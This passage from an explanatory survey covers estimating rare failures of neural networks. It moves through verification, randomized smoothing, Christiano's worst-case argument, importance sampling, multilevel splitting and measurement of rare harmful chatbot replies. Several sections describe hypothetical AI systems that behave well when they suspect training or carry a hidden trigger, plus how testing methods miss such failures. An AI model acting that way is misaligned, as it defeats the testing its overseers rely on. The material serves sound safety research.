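A bump hardly affects the average error, because it fills so little of the cube. Standard results for the average squared error require a number of samples that grows only polynomially with d. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy curve with a single input. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. They also trained 8,640 networks to imitate randomly generated networks with one or three inputs. The largest errors came from spikes that fell between the samples, as in the proof.

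Berner and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of samples needed, using the smoothness argument. The coefficients of each network in the class limit its slope, so a fine enough grid of samples determines the network everywhere to within ε. The number of samples still grows exponentially with d.

The theorem shows that every learning method fails on at least one network in the class. Berner and colleagues leave open whether methods also fail on typical networks. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows nothing else about the function. For example, m samples determine a polynomial in one variable of degree less than m, so a learner who knows that the target is such a polynomial can get every point right. The learner in the theorem also sees only inputs and outputs, whereas the owner of a finished network can read its coefficients.

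### Certifying a region without sampling it

Verification uses those coefficients to prove something about a whole region of inputs at once. Consider a network with two inputs x and y, each between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output z:

a = ReLU(x − y)

b = ReLU(y − x)

z = a + b

Suppose z controls a heater and must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. The difference x − y ranges from −1, when x = 0 and y = 1, to 1, when x = 1 and y = 0. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a lies between 0 and 1. By the same reasoning, b lies between 0 and 1, so z lies between 0 and 2.

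This proof covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them, but it isn't strong enough. The true maximum of z is 1, because x − y and y − x cannot both be positive, but interval arithmetic treats a and b as if both could reach 1 at once.

The remedy is to split the region. If x is at most 0.5, then a is at most 0.5 and b at most 1. If x is at least 0.5, then a is at most 1 and b at most 0.5. Either way z is at most 1.5, which proves the requirement. Splitting y in half as well gives four squares:

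| x | y | Range of x − y | Cap on a | Cap on b | Cap on z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Four calculations give the exact maximum over the square, so they would have revealed a disaster at even a single point, whatever its probability.

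The computation needed for splitting grows quickly. Halving the range of each pixel in a 784-pixel image gives about 10^236 boxes. Verifiers can instead split on whether each ReLU unit is on or off, because fixing these states makes the network linear and easy to maximize. But the network in the example from Berner and colleagues has 270 ReLU units, which gives up to 10^81 combinations. Practical tools split only where the bounds are too loose, and they use bounds that account for dependencies between units. They work best on small regions, where most units stay either on or off throughout.

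### What verifiers handle in practice

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which eight teams worked on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, up from 12 and 8 the year before. All tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to finalize their settings before they saw the final test problems. In a related 2026 competition, four tools attempted problems in which a neural network controls a physical system, so a proof has to cover how the network's outputs change its later inputs.

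For each problem, someone supplies the network and the property to prove, stated as precise conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. One long-used example is a family of networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units, and the conditions concern, for example, the advice it gives when an intruding aircraft is distant and much slower. These conditions can be stated because distance and speed are inputs to the network, whereas a language model has no input or output number that represents harm.

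Verifiers of image classifiers usually check robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for every image within a certain distance of a given one. Researchers then report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. Each proof covers every image in its small region, but the share is an ordinary sample average. It has sampling error and gives no guarantee for images far from the tested ones. An operator can run the verifier on each new image before acting on the answer, but the proof would show only that the network gives the same answer for all nearby images. That answer could still be wrong, as when a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

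Another method, randomized smoothing, works on larger networks because it only has to run them. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and returns the answer the network gives most often. Suppose the network gives this answer with probability at least q under the noise, where q is above one half. Then it stays the most likely answer under the noise for every image within a straight-line distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(q) from the original, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

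Operators must estimate q from a sample, so the rule of three applies again. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, q is at least 0.9997 with 95% confidence, and the radius is 3.4σ. A million copies would extend it only to 4.5σ. Here a sample supports a statement about every input in a region, because averaging over the noise forces the probabilities to change gradually. Averaging creates the smoothness that the heating engineers had to know about beforehand. More noise gives a larger radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

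### Christiano's argument for the worst case

Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that powerful AI systems need some guarantee of this kind, because a catastrophic failure may quickly do irreversible damage. Such a system must never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or with a small probability, so good average performance on the training distribution is not enough.

Christiano mainly wanted to exclude malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to doing something actively bad. He did not ask for a system that never errs, and he called failures of plain incompetence benign. The boundary between the two can blur. If a system guesses a person's preferences slightly wrong and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies its guess, it may end up working against that person with great skill, even though the original error was benign.

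*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay that develops Christiano's proposals, quotes a later version of the distinction in terms of "acceptable" behaviour. Two conditions define acceptable behaviour. First, people can be content with a system that always behaves acceptably and does well on average. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour on every input should not make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, and so does doing nothing of interest. This definition sensibly requires only acceptability to hold on every input, since a guarantee on average is enough for usefulness.

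Christiano saw three ways to get there, none of them new.

In **adversarial training**, a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour, and the developers train the first system on whatever the adversary finds. The adversary can miss failures, however. Christiano imagines a system whose Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. Searching a thousand times longer would find only about ten more failures, and the world at large searches far longer than any developer can. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that some users will deliberately look for inputs that cause catastrophes, with more resources than the developers had, and that an intelligent system might behave well whenever it suspects it is in training.

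In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier for filtering text completions against several kinds of attack. The training made failures harder to find but did not eliminate them, so it fell short of a guarantee. Contractors with a search tool needed 26 minutes instead of 13 to find an input that got past the classifier, and those without the tool needed 44 minutes instead of 20.

Some failures occur only on inputs that no adversary can produce. Christiano gives the example of a system that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The system can check a proposed factorization with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the failure in training. Christiano suggested letting the adversary describe an input instead of producing it, for instance "an input that contains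 the factors of RSA-2048". Developers would then judge how the system would behave on any input that fits the description.

Such descriptions, or pseudo-inputs, must meet two conditions. A good system must be able to behave acceptably on all of them, and the adversary must be able to find a bad one easily if one exists. The first condition rules out descriptions like "inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone", which no system could pass. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes the softer solution of weighting each description by how likely it is to come true in deployment, but that turns the guarantee back into an estimate of a failure probability. One reader also doubted the second condition, because proposing a dangerous situation is usually harder than recognizing one, and the system only has to recognize it.

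Christiano named two obstacles to verification. The first is complexity, the growth in difficulty described above. Developers could reduce it by training the system to be easy to verify and by proving only an undemanding property that it satisfies by a wide margin. The second is specification, since nobody can define "catastrophic" as precisely as engineers can write "z is at most 1.5". Christiano thought this problem looked fatal at first, but he offered partial ways around it. For example, developers could use a slow but trusted model of a human overseer as the specification, and prove that the fast system never does anything the slow model would call catastrophic. This proof would not rule out catastrophes that the slow model fails to recognize.

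One critic replied that verification methods need to consult the specification constantly, and that consulting a model of an overseer takes a lot of compute. Worst-case guarantees might take orders of magnitude more queries than training did, and the ratio might get worse in more complex environments. Christiano answered that if the specification takes somewhat more compute to run than the system, this should only somewhat increase the compute needed for verification. If the property is easy to satisfy and the task itself takes most of the system's capacity, verification might add little to the total. Neither side had measurements to settle this. The calculations with boxes and ReLU units suggest that the critic was right to worry about the general case, but they don't rule out deliberately building a network that is easy to check.

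**Transparency.** Developers can also look inside the system for signs that it would fail under other conditions. Christiano is hopeful mainly because he thinks training makes a system intelligent only in the parts that do something on the training data. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it would have to use those parts, which developers can study as they run on ordinary inputs. The critic took this to mean that systems cannot behave intelligently outside their training data. Christiano replied that he was not assuming this and that his argument concerns only where the intelligence comes from.

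The critic's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that transparency adds safety but gives no guarantee unless someone can show that the tools reveal every possible failure in a form people understand. Christiano saw a related danger that repeatedly training away the failures the tools reveal might leave only those that nobody can understand. He advised treating a catastrophic failure found with the tools as a near miss and seriously reworking the project.

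### The case against demanding the worst case

A requirement that covers every input can be so strict that only useless systems meet it. If the clinic's program marked every message as urgent, it would never delay an urgent one, but it would be useless to the clinic. Some alignment researchers expect most worst-case requirements in machine learning to have no acceptable solution. Accurate prediction on every input cannot be guaranteed without assumptions, as the bump functions show.

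Christiano's distinction is meant to avoid this, because it allows the system to be wrong, or to decline, as long as it does nothing catastrophic. The hope is that a system can stay very far from irreversible actions without getting much worse at its job. This is plausible for a research assistant that doesn't need to touch its data centre's power supply. It is less plausible for a self-driving car, which cannot stay far from every situation in which a mistake could kill someone.

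The requirement may also be stricter than anyone needs. If the input distribution never changes, an input with a probability of 10^-30 will almost certainly never occur. A system that handled a billion inputs a day for a thousand years would meet it with a probability of about 4 × 10^-16. Making the system safe on that input would take effort and almost certainly prevent no harm. This objection is good in principle, but using it requires knowing that the dangerous inputs are that improbable, which testing cannot show. A worst-case guarantee is valuable because it holds however probable those inputs are. The objection fails altogether when people deliberately search for dangerous inputs, because the inputs they send don't follow the original distribution.

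### Low error under every diverse distribution

Loukas, Martinkus and their co-authors note that learning for the worst case is generally impossible. They propose requiring a low average loss under every distribution that is spread widely enough over the possible inputs, rather than a low loss on every input. They measure spread by entropy, which is greatest for the uniform distribution, where all inputs are equally likely. A number γ sets how far below that maximum the entropy may fall. For example, a distribution spread evenly over a hundredth of the domain qualifies if γ is at least ln 100, or about 4.6. Only the uniform distribution qualifies when γ = 0, and the target approaches the worst case as γ grows without limit.

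Loukas and colleagues prove that if a classifier can reach the same error rate whatever distribution it trains on, training on the uniform distribution gives the best guarantee of this kind. Let r be the error rate under the uniform distribution. Then the error rate under any sufficiently diverse distribution is at most the smaller of

(γ + ln 2) / ln(1/r) and r + √(γ/2).

For γ = 0.02, which allows a distribution to leave out about 2% of the domain, a classifier with r = 1% has an error rate of at most 11%. For γ = ln 100, which allows a distribution to cover only a hundredth of the domain, the formula guarantees nothing for this classifier, because its errors could fill exactly that hundredth. At this γ, even an r of one in a million only lowers the cap to 38%, because a distribution can put more than a third of its weight on a tiny set of errors and still be diverse enough if it spreads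 the rest widely.

Developers rarely have uniform training data. Loukas and colleagues suggest giving more weight to examples from sparsely covered parts of the domain, but capping the weights, because a few heavily weighted examples make the result less reliable. In their experiments, this could improve performance on unfamiliar data when developers could estimate the density of the examples reasonably well. They intend the target for varied natural inputs, not for inputs constructed to cause a failure.

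To cap the error rate at 10% for γ = ln 100, the formula requires an r of about 1 in 10^23. By the rule of three, showing that r is this low would take about 3 × 10^23 random tests with no errors.

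## Experiments that estimate failure rates below one in n

A sample of n random tests gives almost no information about failures much rarer than one in n. Testers can learn more by choosing inputs they suspect will cause failures, or by measuring how close the system comes to failing. Several research groups have used these methods to estimate very small failure probabilities, then compared the estimates with results from much larger random samples.

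### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers draw inputs from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then correct for the alteration. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in deployment and Q(x) its probability in the altered test. Let C(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is then

p = Σ P(x) × C(x) = Σ Q(x) × [ P(x)/Q(x) ] × C(x).

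The second sum is an average over inputs drawn from Q, so testers can draw n inputs from Q, count each failure as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, and divide the total by n. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its mean is exactly p, as long as Q(x) is above zero for every input that can occur in deployment and cause a failure. If Q(x) is zero for such an input, its term drops out of the sum.

Suppose that one message in 100,000 to the clinic mentions a certain pair of drugs, and that the program makes a dangerous mistake on a tenth of those messages. Then p is one in a million, and 10,000 random messages have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem. Testers who suspect this pair of drugs could instead draw half of their 10,000 messages from those that mention it and half from the rest. Messages about the pair are then 50,000 times as common in the test as in deployment, so each failure on one counts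 as 1/50,000. The testers see about 500 failures and get

500 × (1/50,000) / 10,000 = 1 in a million.

The typical error of this estimate is about 4%. Random testing would need more than 500 million messages to match it.

The ideal Q would contain only failures, each in proportion to its probability in deployment. Every failure would then have weight p, the probability of failure, so a single test would give the right answer. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that nobody can construct this distribution, because doing so requires knowing p, which is what the testers want to estimate. They have to approximate the distribution, and learning a good approximation takes many examples of failures.

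### Failures that the altered test misses

Suppose the program also makes dangerous mistakes on 3 in a million messages for an unsuspected reason unrelated to the two drugs. The true p is then 4 in a million. Messages of this second kind are half as common in the altered test as in deployment, so 10,000 tests have a 1.5% chance of including one.

In the other 98.5% of cases, the testers again estimate about 1 in a million and calculate a typical error of 4%. The estimate is only a quarter of the true value, and nothing in their data shows this. If one of the unsuspected failures does turn up, it counts as 2 and raises the estimate to about 201 in a million, which is 50 times too high. The possible estimates average out to the correct 4 in a million, but the testers get only one estimate, and it is usually too low. If they had drawn only messages about the two drugs, no number of tests would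 have revealed the second problem.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that importance sampling can systematically underestimate a rare probability, without anyone noticing, when the tester cannot see the system's inner workings. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), importance sampling can also do worse than plain random sampling when the rare event has two or more most likely ways of happening. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) respond by aiming for a reliable bound on the failure probability instead of a precise estimate. They train a neural network to learn which inputs cause failures and use it to design the altered distribution.

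### Learning from weaker agents

Testers need examples of failures to choose a good Q, but a system that rarely fails provides hardly any. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues got their examples from earlier versions of the same system, which failed more often.

Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of agent in simulation. One had to keep a humanoid body standing from a given starting pose, and the other had to drive a car around a track without hitting the walls. While training each agent, they recorded which poses or tracks had led to failures. They trained a predictor on these records to estimate the probability of failure for a given pose or track. To find a failure in the finished humanoid agent, they drew 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only from the one that the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent fell. For the car, they drew 1,000 tracks at a time.

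| Median over five agents | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, episodes until a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving, episodes until a failure | 1,000 | 5 |

Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 episodes, but by the rule of three, random testing would have needed about 330,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Finding a failure by simulating random episodes took 77 hours on average, compared with 6 minutes for the guided search, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler search, which reran the starting poses that had caused failures in training, needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the humanoid. It found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those poses but still fell from others.

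To estimate how often failures occur, Uesato and colleagues used the predictor for importance sampling. They drew random starts and kept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, which they prove is the best choice if the predictor is exact. They ran the agent only on the starts they kept and reweighted the failures. If the predictor overestimates every probability by the same factor, the estimate doesn't change, so the predictor only has to get the relative risks right.

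For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough to get within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. For the car, 750 episodes were enough, compared with 11,000 for random testing. The true values came from 20 million random episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for the car. The humanoid estimate was reliable after far fewer episodes than random testing needs, on average, to see a single failure.

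They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. Of these, 36 never failed during random testing, so the test could not rank those 36. The agent chosen with the predictor's help was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The last version was not the most reliable, so more training had not steadily reduced the rare failures.

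This method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. If the finished agent has a new failure mode, the predictor has no examples of it and may rate those starts as safe. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate will then often be too low. But they note that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk, and that their predictor for the humanoid gives higher failure probabilities to starts unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and relying on the random tests if these find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it catches only failures common enough for random tests to find.

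### Rare outputs of small language models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It scores every possible next token and, in the simplest setting, outputs the one with the highest score. Wu and Hilton used this setting to create rare events whose probabilities they could check. They generated random inputs of a fixed kind, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or shuffled English words, and asked how often the model would output a particular token next.

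The experiments used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input. For each combination, running the model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs gave the true probabilities. The targets were up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use about 2^16 (65,536) model runs. In that many random inputs, even a target with probability 1 in 100,000 appears only 0.66 times on average, and one with probability 1 in a billion almost never appears.

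Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first measures how much each token in each position tends to raise the target's score, then samples each position separately, favouring the tokens that raise it most. It misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, as when a model outputs the target only if the last two input tokens are the same. The second takes a random walk through the possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a higher target score, so it can find such combinations.

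The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding any input that produces the target. Activations are the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. The tester records them for ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target.

The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other splits each recorded set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats those parts as independent, and combines every input's first part with every input's second part. With 65,536 inputs, this makes about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target. If a target with probability p requires both parts to be unusual to about the same degree, the number of inputs needed falls from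 about 1/p to about 1/√p. For a probability of 1 in a billion, that is about 32,000 inputs instead of a billion. Recombining the parts does not help if only one of them matters.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by the Itakura-Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A correct estimate scores zero, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The averages over the eight kinds of input were:

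| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all targets | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation with a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation by recombining parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, one position at a time | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better than extrapolation on all three models, and the random walk had the clearest lead on the largest. But an estimate 11 times too high or about 4 times too low would have a loss of 1.5, so even the best method estimated the probability only roughly. Recombination improved with a much larger budget but levelled off, still behind importance sampling. More data could not help further because the two parts were not really independent.

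These scores overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets. Someone testing a real system would not have those probabilities.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling works only if someone can find inputs that fail. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. No feasible search can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 1 in 2^256 for it. Also, training a model on the failures that importance sampling finds is just adversarial training, whereas lowering an extrapolated estimate might reduce failures that no search has found.

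The experiment differs greatly from the failures people worry about. The input tokens were independent of one another, unlike those in real text, and each event was a single output token, which an operator could block. A dangerous plan would take many tokens, and recognizing it would require judgement.

### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models and probabilities with a method that physicists developed in the 1950s to study particles passing through a barrier. Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It needs a score s that measures how close a case comes to failing, and a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K, the score at which failure occurs. A case can pass a threshold only if it has passed all the lower ones, so

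P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K, given s ≥ L_(K−1)).

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) had already applied this to networks that process images, by making small changes to the image. Text is harder to change gradually, so Parulekar and Liu worked with activations from just before the model's output. Their score is the target token's margin, meaning its score minus the highest score of any other token. The procedure is:

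1. Take 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary inputs and calculate the margin for each.
2. Set the threshold so that 40% of them pass, and record 0.4 as the probability of passing.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
4. Change each copy in 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold. This spreads the copies out over the cases that pass.
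5. Calculate the margins again and repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero, where the model outputs the target. Then multiply all the recorded probabilities, including the share that passed the last threshold.

Since 0.4^23 is about 7 in 10 billion, estimating a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds. If the copies in each round were independent, the final estimate would have a typical error of about 13%. The rounds take about 41 million small steps in total, but each step needs only the last part of the model. On the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 72 and 132 seconds for the two importance sampling methods and 1.3 seconds for recombination.

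The small steps have to follow some distribution of activations, and nobody knows the true one. Parulekar and Liu fitted a distribution with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a bell curve. In one check on strings of hexadecimal characters, 11 of 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low with a bell curve. With the heavy-tailed distribution used in the main experiments, 1 of 12 was, and with an even heavier tail, none were. The choice of distribution hardly mattered on Python code and English words, so a tester who tried only those would have missed the problem. The steps can also lead to activations that no actual text produces.

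Repeating the calculation would not reveal such errors either. Parulekar and Liu ran their method five times on each of 264 targets, and the five estimates agreed closely even where they were far from the true value. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in error, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from differences between targets, mostly in how well the method suited each one.

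### Which error costs more

Parulekar and Liu also scored the methods with a new loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they did not need Wu and Hilton's adjustment. One setting of the loss penalizes underestimates and overestimates by the same factor about equally. Another, close to the Itakura-Saito loss, penalizes a tenfold underestimate nearly five times as much as a tenfold overestimate, and a thousandfold underestimate about 170 times as much as a thousandfold overestimate. They also corrected an error in the published code for recombination, which improved that method's results.

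| Average loss on models with 1 / 2 / 4 layers | Equal costs | Underestimates cost more |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,500 |
| Extrapolation by recombining parts | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,000 / 860 |
| Importance sampling, one position at a time | 225 / 443 / 707 | 84,000 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| Importance sampling by random walk | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |

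Importance sampling performed best in Wu and Hilton's comparison but worst in this one. For the rarest targets, it often found no input that produced the target, so its estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros to a sensible small number, but they could do so only because they already knew the true probabilities of similar targets.

Which of the other two methods is better depends on how much worse underestimates are than overestimates. Multilevel splitting is more accurate overall, but some of its estimates are far too low. Recombination tends to estimate too high, so it does better when underestimates are the more serious error. It may therefore be the better choice for an audit of catastrophic risks, where missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

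The true probabilities of the rarest events are also uncertain. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 2^32 runs, so its measured frequency has a typical error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer beat recombination on every model when both methods used equal compute, and its advantage was mainly on the rarer events. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with other tests, not as certified bounds.

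### Rare harmful replies

The experiments above drew random inputs and took the model's top-scoring token. A reply that always uses the most probable next token is called greedy, and it is the same every time. Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often this happens. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the safety training, and had another model judge the replies.

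| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one greedy reply per request would have found only one harmful reply from Olmo-3-7B, but repeated sampling produced at least one harmful reply to 56 of the 313 requests. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on the greedy test, but under repeated sampling the share of requests that produce a harmful reply differs by ten percentage points between them.

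Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the replies. They drew replies from a proposal model, an altered version of the original that gives harmful replies more often. They weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Both models assign a probability to every reply, so the weights are easy to calculate. As before, the proposal must be able to produce every harmful reply that the original can.

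The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary replies would contain no such case 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues also tried the method on harmless but leading questions, to estimate how often a model flatters the user or invents facts. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for the rarer behaviour.

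Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion, but for one of its rephrasings it was 1.5 in a thousand. They checked the general pattern by ordinary sampling, with 100 replies per request. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 11% of the originals and to 61% of the rephrasings with the highest estimated risk.

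The figure of 5 in a trillion has no such check. A sample of 10,000 replies cannot distinguish it from 1 in a million, and the comparison left out every request whose 10,000 replies included no harmful one. Even a measured rate of 1 in 1,000 is based on only ten harmful replies, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. The experiment supports the method down to about 1 in 10,000, and estimates far below that rely on the proposal covering all the ways the model can give a harmful reply.

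In practice, testers also need the model's weights to build the proposal, and they rely on a judge that makes mistakes. A capable model that behaved badly in ways the judge could not recognize would get a low estimated failure rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no proposal because it draws only from the original model. It regularly shifts the sampling budget towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the rare event, much as multilevel splitting copies the survivors. In tests on small and large models, the method was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling. It too depends on recognizing a dangerous reply before it is finished.

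### Where the limit still holds

These results are consistent with the earlier proof that random tests can rarely distinguish a flawless system from one that fails only on a rare set of inputs F. If testers draw from an altered distribution, the same proof applies, using the probability of F under that distribution. Importance sampling therefore overcomes this limit only if testers make F more likely to be drawn, which requires some clue about F.

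Altering the distribution helps only if testers have some clue about which inputs cause failures. Probabilities add up to one, so making some inputs more likely makes others less likely, and failures among those others become harder to find. In the clinic example, only 5,000 of the 10,000 test messages came from outside the suspected group. If none of those failed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 in 10,000 on the failure rate for such messages. This is twice the bound from 10,000 random messages and 600 times the testers' estimate of 1 in a million. The estimate may well be right, but it depends on the belief that the dangerous mistakes all involve the two drugs.

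The other methods use different evidence. The predictor for the humanoid uses the failures of weaker agents, multilevel splitting uses a score that rises as failure approaches, and activation extrapolation uses the shape of ordinary activations. All three can fail on a system that behaves perfectly until it encounters a hidden trigger, such as Christiano's hypothetical model that misbehaves only when it is given the factors of RSA-2048. If that model's activations on all other inputs matched those of a harmless model, the methods tested on the small language models would give both the same estimate.

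The results are encouraging for failures with warning signs. The 1/n limit applies to testers who draw random inputs and record only passes and failures. The experiments show that testers with more access, or with knowledge of how failures arise, can sometimes estimate much smaller probabilities. They can also test their assumptions on more common events first. Wu and Hilton, like Parulekar and Liu, tuned their methods on outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which take little computation to measure directly. But a method that works in that range may not work for rarer outputs. The overestimates from recombination, for instance, grew as the events became rarer. Parulekar and Liu could see this only because the models were small enough to run billions of times each.

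## Experiments that forecast the worst deployment input from near-failures

Even when a model passes every test, it comes closer to failing on some inputs than on others. A chatbot that refuses two dangerous requests may have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering one and a 1 in a billion chance of answering the other, but a pass/fail test counts both as passes. Jones and colleagues measure these chances on a random sample of queries, then extrapolate from the highest ones to estimate the chance of failure on the worst query in a much larger deployment. The method assumes that the highest chances grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases, but unlike importance sampling, it doesn't require any idea of which inputs are dangerous.

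### From near-failures to a forecast

The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that a reply to it, sampled as in normal use, shows the behaviour being tested for. Testers can estimate it by sampling many replies to the same query. If the behaviour is replying with a particular sentence, they can calculate it exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply.

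Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p). The score is −2.6 for a p of one in a million, −1.9 for 1 in 1,000, 0.4 for 50% and 4.6 for 99%. It has no upper limit, so any extrapolated score corresponds to a probability below 1. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of queries that score at least s) = a × s + b.

For this fit, about 1 query in n reaches the highest of n scores, about 2 in n reach the second highest, and so on. The forecast for the highest score among N queries is the value of s at which the fitted share equals 1/N.

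Suppose the clinic tests a chatbot on 1,000 random messages, looking for replies that recommend a dangerous dose. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000, the tenth highest is 1 in 100,000, and the eight in between fall on the line through these two. This line has a = −4.5 and b = −15.6.

| Share of messages | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.44 | 10^-5 | test |
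| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 10^-3 | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.42 | 10^-1.8, or 1.6% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.91 | 10^-1.08, or 8.3% | forecast |
| 1 in a million | −0.40 | 10^-0.65, or 22% | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of messages multiplies the exponent by 0.6. With these scores, a test with one reply per message would show no dangerous reply 99.8% of the time. But the worst of a million messages has a forecast 22% chance of getting one. Over all million messages, the line implies about nine dangerous replies, more than half of them from messages that each have a chance below 3%.

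The forecast is sensitive to the few scores used to compute it. If the highest elicitation probability had been 1 in 10,000, with the tenth-highest unchanged and the others still on the line between them, the forecast for a million messages would have been 0.9% instead of 22%.

### Why the scores might follow a line

The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem concerns the highest of n independent values, suitably rescaled. If the distribution of this maximum settles down as n grows, it must approach one of three types. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value above x is

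1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)).

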